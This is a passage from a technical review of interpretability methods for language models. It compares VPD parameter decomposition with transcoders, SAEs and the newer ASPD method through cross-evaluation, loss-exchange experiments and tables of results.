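The end-to-end SAEs mentioned earlier are an early case, with the same form of decomposition throughout. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with three different losses, all with an L1 penalty. The local loss is the usual squared error at the layer where the SAE sits. The end-to-end loss replaces it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the SAE inserted. For a distribution $p$ and its approximation $q$, this is

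$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{q_v},$$

which is zero only when the two agree on every token $v$. The combined loss adds squared error at all the later layers to the end-to-end loss. The table compares three SAEs from the middle of the model with similar loss degradation.

| Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | Loss degradation | Squared error at later layers | Similar latents across seeds |
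|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | Low | Yes |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | High | No |
| Combined | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | Low | Yes |

The end-to-end SAE needs fewer than half as many active latents as the local SAE for the same effect on the output, but the local SAE has lower squared error at later layers. The combined SAE does well on both measures, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it was trained on both. The local SAE's error at later layers is more informative. It was trained only on error at its own layer, yet it matches the combined SAE at later layers, though it uses nearly twice as many latents to do so.

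Braun and colleagues considered whether training on the evaluation measure is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. They argued that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it is right to train for that. The end-to-end SAE's high error at later layers shows that this argument has limits. The researchers had foreseen this risk, so they tried the combined loss.

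They also measured how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a short written explanation of it, which was not a training objective for any of the SAEs. At similar L0, the local and combined SAEs did equally well. At similar loss degradation, the combined SAE's latents scored higher in two of the three layers tested.

### What VPD trains on

VPD also trains on the model's output, but with a stricter requirement than matching it once. For each subcomponent $c$ on each token, the causal importance $g_c$ sets a lower limit on a mask $m_c$:

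$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps a mask of 1. One with importance 0.2 can have any mask from 0.2 to 1, and $r_c = 0.5$ gives it a mask of 0.6. The masks produce a new weight matrix,

$$W'(r) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top} + m_\Delta \Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever part of the original matrix the subcomponents leave out. Its importance is always zero, so the model should work with or without it. The masked-reconstruction loss is the KL divergence between the original output and the output with the new matrices:

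$$\mathcal{L}(r) = D_{\text{KL}}\big( f(x \mid W)\, \big\|\, f(x \mid W'(r)) \big).$$

Ideally this loss would be small for every permitted $r$. Bushnaq and colleagues approximate this with two equally weighted samples of $r$. The random sample draws each $r_c$ uniformly between 0 and 1. For the adversarial sample, an optimizer adjusts each $r_c$ by gradient ascent to maximize the loss. It takes three steps per training step and carries its values over from batch to batch. Both samples apply masks to a random subset of the model's 24 matrices and leave the rest intact.

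The requirement covers every combination because removing parts together can hide what each does. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. VPD should therefore mark both as important, whereas a method that only tested removing them together could mark both as unimportant.

An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict a test. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits still add a little interference. If 1,000 of them each add $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, the total is typically around $32\varepsilon$, but an adversary that removes only the negative contributions leaves about $500\varepsilon$, enough to ruin the output even if the decomposition is sound. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same $r_c$ for every sequence in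 a batch during evaluation. Because the interference on one input is unrelated to the interference on another, the adversary then has to find faults that affect many inputs.

The cross-evaluation table cannot usefully include a transcoder's score on the ablation test, because a transcoder would pass automatically, whatever mechanism it had learned. An inactive transcoder latent contributes nothing to the output, so multiplying it by any mask leaves the output unchanged. The comparison therefore has to use measures that both methods can fail.

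### The first comparison

VPD degraded the loss less than the layerwise transcoders did under all three counts of active units. The transcoders had dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the comparison is arguably unfair because only VPD was trained on the final output.

VPD also trained on about 26 times as much data as the transcoders. It trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 13.1 billion tokens in total, while the transcoders trained on 500 million. More data might not have helped the transcoders much. Braun and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement when they doubled the training data for local SAEs on GPT-2 small, though that was a different method on a different model.

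A full cross-evaluation would also score both methods on squared error inside the network, which is the transcoders' objective. Partial results exist for VPD. Under random masks, its squared error on hidden activations was 0.41, compared with 0.33 for a version also trained on this error, so standard VPD does fairly well on a measure it isn't trained on. The error was 0.85 when the causal importances themselves were used as masks, which is closer to how one would use the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues do not compare these figures with the transcoders' errors. They also doubt that a perfect score would be desirable, because some variation in hidden activations is interference that doesn't affect the output.

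### Three ways to replace the MLPs

In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the difference in training signal by training new transcoders on the KL divergence of the model's output. This raised a choice that layerwise training avoids. When transcoders replace several MLPs, what input should the later ones receive? There are three replacement protocols:

- With error-propagating replacement, each transcoder reads the modified residual stream, including the errors of earlier transcoders.
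- With clean-input replacement, each transcoder reads the residual stream that the original model would have computed.
- With single-layer replacement, a transcoder takes the place of one MLP while the others stay intact, and the score is an average over the four layers.

They trained per-layer transcoders with 8, 16 or 32 active latents under each of the three protocols, then scored every transcoder under all three protocols. The table gives loss degradation, with ranges where the paper reports them. A dash marks a score that appears only in a plot.

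| Method and training protocol | Scored with error propagation | Scored with clean inputs | Scored one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 | – |
| Transcoders, clean-input | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best | – |
| Transcoders, single-layer | 0.56–0.99 | – | 0.13–0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | about 0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Taking a geometric average over tokens, a degradation of 0.18 divides the probability of the correct next token by about 1.2, one of 0.42 divides it by 1.5, and one of 2.9 divides it by 18. The clean-input transcoders therefore go from the best replacement of all four MLPs to a nearly useless one when their inputs contain errors. Cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern.

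Bushnaq and colleagues report that "VPD's Pareto domination disappears" under matched objectives, and they emphasise VPD's stability instead. With clean inputs and 16 active latents, the matched transcoders reach 0.23, against 0.42 for VPD. Transcoders trained with one MLP replaced at a time also do better than VPD when evaluated that way. With error propagation, the best matched transcoders do at least as well as VPD.

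### Best case and worst case

If we judge each method by its best protocol, the single-layer transcoders come first at 0.13, followed by the clean-input transcoders at 0.18. VPD's best is about 0.32. If we judge by the worst protocol, VPD comes first at about 0.42. The single-layer transcoders reach at least 0.56, the error-propagating ones at least 1.6, and the clean-input ones at least 2.9.

A method's average score depends on how often it is used under a protocol that differs from the one used in training. Suppose a researcher is choosing between VPD, which scores 0.42 with both clean inputs and propagated errors, and clean-input transcoders, which score 0.18 with clean inputs and 2.9 with propagated errors. VPD has the lower average if more than about 9% of uses involve propagated errors.

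The single-layer transcoders come closer to VPD. At their best settings, they average about 0.35 across single-layer and error-propagating replacement, which is within VPD's range. Dividing each score by the best score under the same protocol puts them ahead on these two protocols, with a worst ratio of $0.56/0.32 \approx 1.8$ compared with at least $0.32/0.13 \approx 2.5$ for VPD. The claim that VPD is more robust therefore depends on measuring robustness by absolute loss, or on including the transcoders trained on several replacements at once.

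The comparison also depends on whether "transcoders" count as one method or several. A researcher who can retrain for each use would pick the matching transcoder and do at least as well as VPD under all three protocols, but this isn't possible for someone who wants one set of parts that stays valid when the intervention changes.

### Whether the sparsity levels match

VPD uses 205 subcomponents per token across 24 matrices, an average of 8.5 per matrix. Each MLP has two matrices, so if these are typical, VPD uses about 17 subcomponents per MLP. By number of units, the fairest comparison is then a transcoder with 8 or 16 active latents, depending on whether we count by matrix or by MLP. By number of active weights, it is a transcoder with about 43, more than any of the output-trained transcoders in the table. Using the clean-input transcoders that reach 0.18 with 32 latents therefore favors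 the transcoders by number of units but disadvantages them by number of active weights. The jump to 2.9 or more occurs at every sparsity level tested, so none of these adjustments could explain it.

Other differences favour VPD. Its training can use more active units in some layers than in others, and the number ranges from 19 per token in the second layer to 92 in the last. The per-layer transcoders, at a given setting, average the same number in every layer.

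The networks that choose the active units differ even more. A transcoder's encoder reads one token position and applies one matrix. VPD's causal importance function is an eight-layer transformer that reads the whole sequence, including tokens after the current one. By the layer sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues list, it has about 540 million parameters, some 19 times as many as the 28 million weights it helps to decompose. Training does little to encourage leaking the next token through the masks, because the training target is the original model's output, which cannot depend on later tokens. But later tokens do help the function predict which subcomponents the rest of the sequence will need, and a transcoder's encoder lacks that information.

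Both selectors also have to filter out interference between overlapping directions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced an earlier form of parameter decomposition, points out that a transcoder does this with thresholds, while parameter decomposition uses estimates of causal effect. At equal L0, the two methods therefore select equally few parts, but their selectors differ greatly in power.

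### Is the gap the cost of faithfulness?

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the results in terms of mechanistic faithfulness. They argue that a transcoder trained with propagated errors learns to correct for the errors of earlier transcoders, so it no longer approximates its own MLP. VPD learns no such corrections, and they describe its worse scores in matched settings as "the expected cost of faithfulness". Exact copies of the MLPs would indeed score the same under all three protocols, and most of the transcoders do not.

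Transcoders can learn the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note by Olah (2025), gives an example with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns the correct solution, with one latent for positive values of each coordinate and another for negative values. When Olah made 5% of the training inputs copies of a single vector with three nonzero coordinates, the transcoder learned an extra latent that detected this vector and produced the full output by itself. The layer has no such mechanism, but the sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because it needs only one active latent, while the correct solution needs three.

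The same note gives a reason not to extend the result to all transcoders. A layerwise transcoder has to match the true activations after every step, which limits how far its computation can depart from the model's. Training on the final output alone removes this limit. The most brittle transcoders in the appendix are output-trained ones that learned to replace all four MLPs together, so their failure is weak evidence about the layerwise transcoders that most researchers use.

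Sensitivity to the protocol is also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. Transcoders always leave some error because they approximate smooth nonlinear functions with a limited set of latents, and these errors accumulate even if each transcoder copies its MLP as closely as possible. The single-layer transcoders fit this pattern, since inserting all four together causes a degradation of 0.56 to 0.99, compared with 0.52 to 0.76 for four times their single-layer degradation.

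VPD's loss increases do not add up in this way. Replacing one MLP raises the loss by at least 0.32 on average, so four independent errors would raise it by around 1.3, but replacing all four raises it by no more than about 0.42. Masking all 24 matrices, including attention, raised the loss by only 0.23 in the main evaluation. If the evaluations are otherwise alike, VPD's errors partly cancel when they occur together, which would be a milder form of the compensation that Bushnaq and colleagues find in the transcoders. But the evaluations may differ in ways that matter, so adding masked layers one at a time would be a better test.

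A more direct objection is that VPD was trained on something close to all three tests. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute its stability partly to training masks that resemble both error-propagating and clean-input replacement. On this view, VPD is stable because it was trained with many kinds of replacement, whereas each transcoder was trained with only one. Its worst-case lead would then come partly from being scored on its own objective again.

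The VPD paper has a partial answer. The tests round the masks, fully keeping every subcomponent with importance above zero and removing the rest. VPD does not train on this setting directly, and the paper reports that adding it to the loss easily makes reconstruction almost perfect. The loss leaves it out because a decomposition can do well on this setting without capturing the model's computation. Random masks also rarely come close to it, since on average they leave unimportant subcomponents half on.

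But the test masks lie within the range that the adversary searches. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a version without the adversarial loss, its performance fell most at small values of $r$, where unimportant subcomponents are almost fully removed, much as the rounded test removes them fully. The adversarial loss therefore seems to train VPD for conditions very like the test, even if the exact masks never occur in training.

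A fairer comparison would use a transcoder trained by switching at random between the three protocols. If it became as stable as VPD, the variety of training conditions would explain the difference in stability. If it remained unstable, or became stable only at a much higher loss, that would strengthen the case that the methods' different forms explain it. Each transcoder in the appendix was trained under a single protocol, so the results fit either explanation.

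### Longer searches by the adversary

VPD's own objective can also test faithfulness if the adversary is given longer to search. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Some ways of removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore make the model far worse than uniform guessing.

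The argument about interference is a reason to tolerate some failure, but it doesn't easily excuse this one, because the adversary had to use the same values of $r_c$ across a batch of 128 sequences. This restriction was meant to stop it from exploiting the noise on individual inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and think substantially better results are possible, but they do not know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing a model, and whether those are likely to include the dangerous combinations.

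Whether local explanations can be combined depends on how robust the decomposition is. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second. With a robust decomposition, a researcher can keep both sets and reproduce both outputs. With a fragile one, adding the second set may prevent the first output from being reproduced. VPD's stability across the three protocols shows only that it withstands a few natural interventions, which is a much weaker property than withstanding any combination.

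### Feature splitting, seeds and readability

Some comparisons use measures that neither method minimizes directly. To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with between half and four times the original number of available subcomponents. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 every time, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction. The transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether the dictionary held 4,000 or 32,000.

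VPD's loss discourages splitting a mechanism into many subcomponents. Suppose a mechanism needs two subcomponents and VPD learned 100 specialized ones instead, each important on only a few inputs. The right one alone would reproduce the output, but random masks would also switch on the other 99 at about half strength, so the combined output would be too large and point in the wrong direction. The flat count is good evidence that the loss works as intended, but it is weaker as a neutral comparison because the transcoders' losses don't discourage splitting.

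A geometric check gave an even larger difference. A unit from a small dictionary and one from a large dictionary counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their output directions was above 0.5. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the large one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's figure could also be low because the runs found different directions altogether, as the seed results suggest.

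| Method | Mean max cosine similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, layerwise training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, layerwise training | 0.61 |
| VPD, reading directions $v_c$ | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions $u_c$ | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, output training | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, output training | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents $u_c v_c^{\top}$ | 0.28 |

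On average, a VPD writing direction's best match in another run has a similarity of 0.48, just below the threshold for counting as a match. So many subcomponents probably have no match in another run, let alone two, whether or not any of them split. The flat count of subcomponents in use does not have this weakness.

The layerwise transcoders are clearly more consistent across seeds than VPD, which reverses the order of the first comparison. The objective seems to matter more here than the form of decomposition. When per-layer transcoders were trained on the output, their similarity across seeds fell from 0.81 to 0.44, slightly below VPD's. The end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 had shown the same instability. VPD's similarity is still well above the roughly 0.13 its directions had before training.

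Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this. A network may have many equally faithful decompositions, so different runs could find different ones without any of them being wrong. This possibility weakens the idea that VPD has found the network's own mechanisms. A researcher who names a subcomponent in one run may also be unable to find it in the next.

They also compared readability by intruder detection, in which a language model has to pick out the one input that does not activate a unit from among several that do. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as layerwise transcoder latents and better than output-trained ones. Training transcoders on the output made the comparison of objectives fairer, but it also made the transcoders harder to read. VPD's result may not carry over to larger models, since it scored at chance when Cao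 and colleagues applied it to a matrix in Gemma-2-2B.

### The assumption that both methods share

Scoring each method on the other's objective can only reveal biases that differ between the methods. VPD and transcoders are both trained to have few active units per token, so no entry in the table shows whether that is the right thing to look for.

This was the main criticism in the forum thread where Bushnaq and colleagues announced the work. Commenters did not dispute the transcoder comparison itself. One argued that the most important circuits may be active on many tokens. Their examples were circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught, or for steering a story towards a happy outcome. Such circuits might be fairly sparse during pretraining and much more active after later training. The commenter also doubted that transformers are very sparse in general.

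One of the paper's authors replied that VPD can find parts that are almost always in use. In the model's second layer, two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The author conceded that VPD would have difficulty if a layer had many circuits that were all active at every position. If the circuits are sometimes inactive, separating them should lower the training loss, though the author did not know whether the optimizer would separate them in practice. Even in theory, VPD could not separate circuits that always switch on and off together.

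## Retraining each method with the other's loss

Cross-evaluation can show that a method's lead depends on the measure, but not whether the lead comes from the form of decomposition or from the loss. Loss exchange separates the two by training new versions that keep the form but add or remove one term of the loss, then scoring every version on all the measures.

Write $S(F, L)$ for the score of form $F$ trained with loss $L$. The gap between methods A and B is then

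$$S(A, L_A) - S(B, L_B) = \big[S(A, L_A) - S(A, L_B)\big] + \big[S(A, L_B) - S(B, L_B)\big].$$

Only the loss changes in the first bracket, and only the form changes in the second. Both brackets need $S(A, L_B)$, the score of A's form trained with B's loss, and cross-evaluation does not involve training that version. The difference can also be split using $S(B, L_A)$ instead. If the two splits give different results, the effect of the loss depends on the form, and vice versa.

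The output-trained transcoders in the VPD paper were a partial exchange. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues ran a fuller one from the other side and introduced a new method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD).

### A transcoder rewritten as a parameter decomposition

VPD's losses act on weight components, so a transcoder needs weight components before it can be trained with them. Cao and colleagues take one weight matrix $W$ with input $x$ and output $y = Wx$, and write every method's reconstruction as

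$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^{\top} x)\, u_c .$$

The gate $g_c$ determines whether component $c$ takes part. In VPD it is the causal importance. For a transcoder without biases, let $v_c$ be a latent's encoder vector and $u_c$ its decoder vector, and set $g_c = 1$ when $v_c^{\top} x > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Then $g_c\,(v_c^{\top}x)$ equals $\max(v_c^{\top}x, 0)$, the activation of an ordinary ReLU latent. The transcoder in the experiments selects its active latents with BatchTopK instead. It also replaces a single matrix, whereas the transcoders discussed so far replace a whole MLP, including its nonlinearity.

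Unlike in VPD, nothing makes the rewritten transcoder's components add up to $W$. Suppose $W$ is the number 1, so the output equals the input. A transcoder can reproduce this with two latents, one with $v = u = 1$ for positive inputs and one with $v = u = -1$ for negative inputs. The products $uv$ are both 1, so the components sum to 2 instead of 1. Subtracting one of them from $W$ leaves 0, which makes the output 0 for all inputs, including those on which that latent never fired.

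After the rewriting, a transcoder no longer passes VPD's ablation test automatically, because its threshold is now a gate that a mask can override. If the input is 1 and a mask switches on the inactive latent in the example, that latent adds $(-1)(-1) = 1$ and the output doubles. VPD's ablation loss would penalize this solution, but a single component with $v = u = 1$ would pass the test.

### How ASPD works

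ASPD gives each component a reading direction that is separate from its gate. An encoder reads the residual stream $r$ near the matrix and produces a sparse code $s$ with BatchTopK. The code has two uses. A decoder rebuilds $r$ from it, as in an SAE, and component $c$ is switched on whenever $s_c$ is above zero. Training minimizes

$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert_2^2,$$

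with each error divided by the variance of its target. The first term, which Cao and colleagues call the internal loss, requires the active components to reproduce the matrix's own output. The second ties every component to a feature of the residual stream.

The tie is meant to narrow down the many possible decompositions of a matrix. Ideally, one would measure how removing each component changes each feature, and train to keep the number of such effects small. With 36,864 components and as many features, this would require checking about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. Sharing the code between features and gates is a substitute that takes less compute.

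### Four measures on three matrices

Cao and colleagues decomposed the input matrix of the first MLP in GPT-2 small, the output matrix of the layer-13 MLP in Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix of layer 17 in Qwen-3-8B. They trained every method on 2 billion tokens with a target L0 of 32. They used 24,576 components for the GPT-2 matrix and 36,864 for each of the others.

For intruder detection, Cao and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the judge. In each trial, it received four short passages centred on tokens where a component fires and one intruder passage from another component, so guessing at random scores 0.2. They ran ten trials on each of 200 components per method. If the judge either recognizes the pattern or guesses, a score of $s$ means that it recognizes the pattern in $(s - 0.2)/0.8$ of trials, which is 60% for a score of 0.68 and 21% for a score of 0.37.

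Overlap measures how redundant two components are. It is the number of distinct tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires. Redundancy can also lower the intruder score, because a passage from one component is hard to pick out as the intruder among passages from another that fires on the same tokens.

The other two measures use a separate SAE trained on the matrix's output. For meaning matching, Cao and colleagues pair each component with the SAE latent that it affects most. The judge compares passages for the two and gives 3 points for similar meanings, 2 if it is unsure and 1 for different meanings. The final score is the average number of points minus the average for random pairs. For weight editing, they pick an SAE latent as a target, subtract the components that affect it most from the weight matrix, and measure what share of the total change in the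 SAE's latents falls on the target. They divide this by the share when the same number of random components is subtracted, so a ratio of 1 is no better than a random edit.

Each cell gives the results for GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen in that order.

| Method | Intruder score | Overlap | Meaning matching | Editing ratio, one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68, 0.62, 0.57 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 | 1.02, 0.30, 0.61 | 3.1, 2.7, 6.7 |
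| Transcoder | 0.54, 0.29, 0.60 | 0.00, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.94, 0.27, 0.64 | 3.0, 4.3, 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.01, 0.44, 0.18 | 0.31, −0.02, 0.17 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 |
| VPD with internal loss | 0.43, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.00, 0.14, 0.24 | 0.45, 0.07, 0.10 | 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 |

VPD is well behind ASPD and the transcoder on the larger models. ASPD's advantage over the transcoder is much less consistent and comes mainly from the Gemma intruder score and the Qwen edits. The ratio overstates the precision of the Qwen edits, since only about 5% of the change falls on the target for ASPD and the transcoder, and 2% for VPD. ASPD's ratio is higher than the transcoder's because its random edits put less of their change on the target, roughly 0.8% compared with 2%.

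### Adding and removing the ablation loss

Cao and colleagues started from the transcoder and from VPD with the internal loss, then added or removed two of VPD's losses: the ablation loss and a sum penalty on the difference between $W$ and the sum of the components. The table gives intruder scores, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.02 to ±0.04.

| Form | Losses besides the internal loss | GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
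|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | None | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Transcoder | Sum penalty | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Transcoder | Ablation | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| VPD | Sum penalty and ablation | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VPD | Sum penalty | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| VPD | Ablation | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

These results don't support the ablation loss alone as the reason VPD's components are hard to read. Adding that loss to the transcoder lowers its score to about chance on GPT-2 and Qwen. But removing it from VPD lowers VPD's score on GPT-2 from 0.43 to 0.28, and raises it on Qwen only from 0.24 to 0.27, far below the transcoder's 0.60.

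Whether the transcoder or VPD does better on GPT-2 depends on the loss. With their original losses, they score about the same, 0.45 for the transcoder with the sum penalty and 0.42 for VPD with the ablation loss. The transcoder leads by 0.17 when both have the sum penalty, and VPD leads by 0.24 when both have the ablation loss. An exchange needs both directions because retraining only one method would show only one of these leads.

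These pairs match only approximately. VPD's form comes with its own sparsity penalty and a transformer that computes the gates. The ablation loss also differs, because Cao and colleagues gave the transcoder only the part with random masks. They report that the adversarial part would have required a meaningful change to the transcoder's architecture. They also replaced VPD's partial masks with masks that are fully on or off.

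Transcoders are poorly suited to even this part of the loss. On GPT-2, 32 components are active on an average token, and random masks switch on about half of the other 24,544, so the contributions of those extra components must be tiny or cancel out. But the same vector $v_c$ determines both when a transcoder's latent fires and how strongly it reads the input, so training can't adjust one without the other. VPD and ASPD separate the two. ASPD would have been a fairer test of the loss, but Cao and colleagues did not train it that way and say adapting it would take non-trivial effort.

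The strength of the added loss may also matter. The paper reports only one weight per model (0.5 on GPT-2, 0.0011 on Gemma and 1.4 on Qwen), chosen to keep the loss terms in proportion. A weaker loss might have made the transcoder more robust without making it unreadable. The paper also doesn't report whether the loss it did add made the transcoder more robust, so we can't weigh any gain in robustness against the lost readability.

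The ablation loss makes weight editing work worse with the transcoder and better with VPD. Adding it to the transcoder lowers the ratio on all three models, for example from 3.0 to 0.6 on GPT-2. Removing it from VPD also lowers the ratio on all three, for example from 1.1 to 0.4 on Qwen, though VPD's edits are little better than random even with the loss.

### Which activations count

In the scores above, a component counts as active whenever its causal importance is above zero. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer a cut-off of 0.1, which had improved VPD's intruder scores on their four-layer model. Cao and colleagues also tested this cut-off.

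| Method | GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, importance above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with internal loss, importance above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

With the higher cut-off, VPD is level with the transcoder on GPT-2 but still behind ASPD, and it remains near chance on the larger models. The version with the internal loss does better there, scoring 0.38 on Gemma against the transcoder's 0.29. Cao and colleagues conclude that neither version produces interpretable components on the larger models. That conclusion is fair for plain VPD but too strong for the version with the internal loss.

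### No score on VPD's own measure

Cao and colleagues never measure how far the model's output diverges when an adversary chooses the ablations, which the VPD paper describes as the most important test of a decomposition. They also don't report loss degradation or reconstruction error, so it is unclear how much of each matrix's behaviour the 32 active components account for. ASPD's components could be easier to read because they leave out more of that behaviour.

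Readability is not a substitute for these measures. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a spurious decomposition with one component per training input, each built to give the right output on that input and marked as unimportant on all others. It would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without using anything about how the model works. A similar lookup table with one component per topic could score very well on intruder detection. VPD's ablation loss rules out such solutions for the same reason it discourages feature splitting.

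Intruder detection and overlap also depend only on when a component fires. In ASPD, the gate determines this, and it is trained to be a sparse code for the residual stream. Replacing every $u_c$ and $v_c$ with random vectors after training would leave both scores unchanged. ASPD's high intruder scores therefore show that it has learned a readable code for activations, as SAEs often do, but they are not evidence that it has divided the weights correctly.

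Meaning matching and weight editing test the weight components, but the SAE used for both closely resembles ASPD and the transcoder. All three use BatchTopK with an L0 of 32, the same learning rate and the same auxiliary losses. The internal loss also trains the writing directions $u_c$ to reconstruct $y$ from a few active units, which is the SAE's task. On Qwen, ASPD's gate even reads the residual stream after the matrix's output has been added to it. The resemblance can't explain the whole gap, because VPD with the internal loss has the same reconstruction target, yet its edits are about as good as random ones.

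### Who tuned VPD, and for what

Bushnaq and colleagues published a recipe for applying VPD to new models, in which they warn that the weight of the sparsity penalty is among the most sensitive settings and usually needs tuning. Cao and colleagues used the same weight, $10^{-5}$, for all three models and found that the penalty was often too weak or too strong.

To fix this, they added a controller that adjusts the penalty during training to hold L0 near its target. They used it in every version of VPD with the internal loss but not in plain VPD, which they wanted to keep faithful to the original. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of the internal loss with that of the controller. In a separate test, adding the controller to plain VPD hardly changed its intruder scores, which were 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen, so poor control of sparsity doesn't explain why those scores are low.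 But it lowered the editing ratio on GPT-2 from 0.9 to 0.2. With both the controller and the internal loss, the ratio was 0.3, so the internal loss itself made almost no difference to editing on GPT-2.

Other settings also depart from the recipe. It recommends no more than about twice as many subcomponents as the matrix needs. Cao and colleagues used 24,576 for the GPT-2 matrix, eight times as many as the original VPD work used for a matrix of the same shape. The recipe also calls for a causal importance function between half and twice as deep as the model. Theirs had four blocks for GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and five for Gemma and Qwen, which have 26 and 36. They trained VPD on only about 15% as many tokens as the original work did.

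It is hard to know how much any of this hurt VPD's results. VPD's developers had found that quadrupling the number of subcomponents barely changed performance, and one matrix may need less data and a smaller importance function than a whole network. But they had also swept its settings extensively during development, and Cao and colleagues describe no comparable search. The earlier comparison had the opposite problem, since VPD's developers trained the transcoders. In both cases, the gap between the methods may partly reflect how well the experimenters knew each one.

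Decomposing a single matrix may be a larger handicap for VPD. VPD learns from changes in the model's final output, and one attention matrix in the middle of Qwen may have little effect on that output. If removing the entire matrix barely changed the predictions, VPD would have almost no training signal. The internal loss avoids this problem because its target is the matrix's own output. Cao and colleagues present this as an advantage for larger models. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't isolate model size because the three matrices also differ in type and depth. Telling these explanations apart would require testing several matrices in each model.

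### The case for keeping the ablation loss

Cao and colleagues left the ablation loss out of ASPD, but they argue that it encourages modular components, which can be removed in any combination, and that it prevents feature splitting by design. They are unsure whether such components can be obtained, or whether the components would help in practice beyond making edits easier in the ideal case.

Their case study gives some reason to want the loss. They used ASPD to split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing selected components from the weights suppressed the attention patterns they were thought to produce, which is good evidence that those components matter. But the decomposition contained many components for a token that follows a name, and only a few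 of them mattered for the task. Cao and colleagues suggest feature splitting as a possible cause.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a different reason for keeping adversarial ablation in VPD. In their forum announcement, they report that it seemed important for identifying which subcomponents a model needed to produce a particular output.

Separate work shows that training with ablations can produce components that are easy to edit. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the parts of a model that process chosen inputs and left the rest undivided. Sharkey is also an author of the VPD paper. They targeted the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" in a 12-block transformer about the size of GPT-2 small and found 248 subcomponents. Removing those specific to the two prompts erased the completions "np" and "pd",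 with a KL divergence below 0.01 on other text. They also swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, which made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", although training never optimized for this.

This result suggests that the ablation loss doesn't make components useless for editing. But it doesn't contradict VPD's poor editing scores on GPT-2, because the tasks differ so much. Vigouroux and Sharkey edited two short memorized sequences across the whole network and judged the edits by the model's output, while Cao and colleagues edited one matrix and judged the edits by an SAE's latents. Vigouroux and Sharkey also describe their editing task as relatively easy and say that scaling full parameter decomposition is costly and risky.

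Their work came before ASPD, so it isn't a reply. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published response from the VPD group and no published independent replication. The October version of the VPD paper keeps its April text and doesn't discuss ASPD. Both groups have released their code, so other researchers could measure ASPD's divergence under adversarial ablation, or repeat the exchange with VPD tuned separately for each model.

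## Artificial activations with known features

Artificial activations let researchers check a method's parts against known features. Cross-evaluation and loss exchange can't do this, because the features a real network uses are unknown. A researcher chooses the features, builds activation vectors from them, trains an SAE on the vectors and compares its latents with the chosen features. These tests suit SAEs best, since transcoders and parameter decomposition also need a network to decompose.

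### Making the activations

A generator starts with a fixed list of unit vectors $f_1, \dots, f_N$, one for each feature. They are usually random, and there are more of them than dimensions, so they overlap as features in superposition do. To make one activation, the generator decides which features fire, draws a strength $c_i$ for each of these, and adds up the results:

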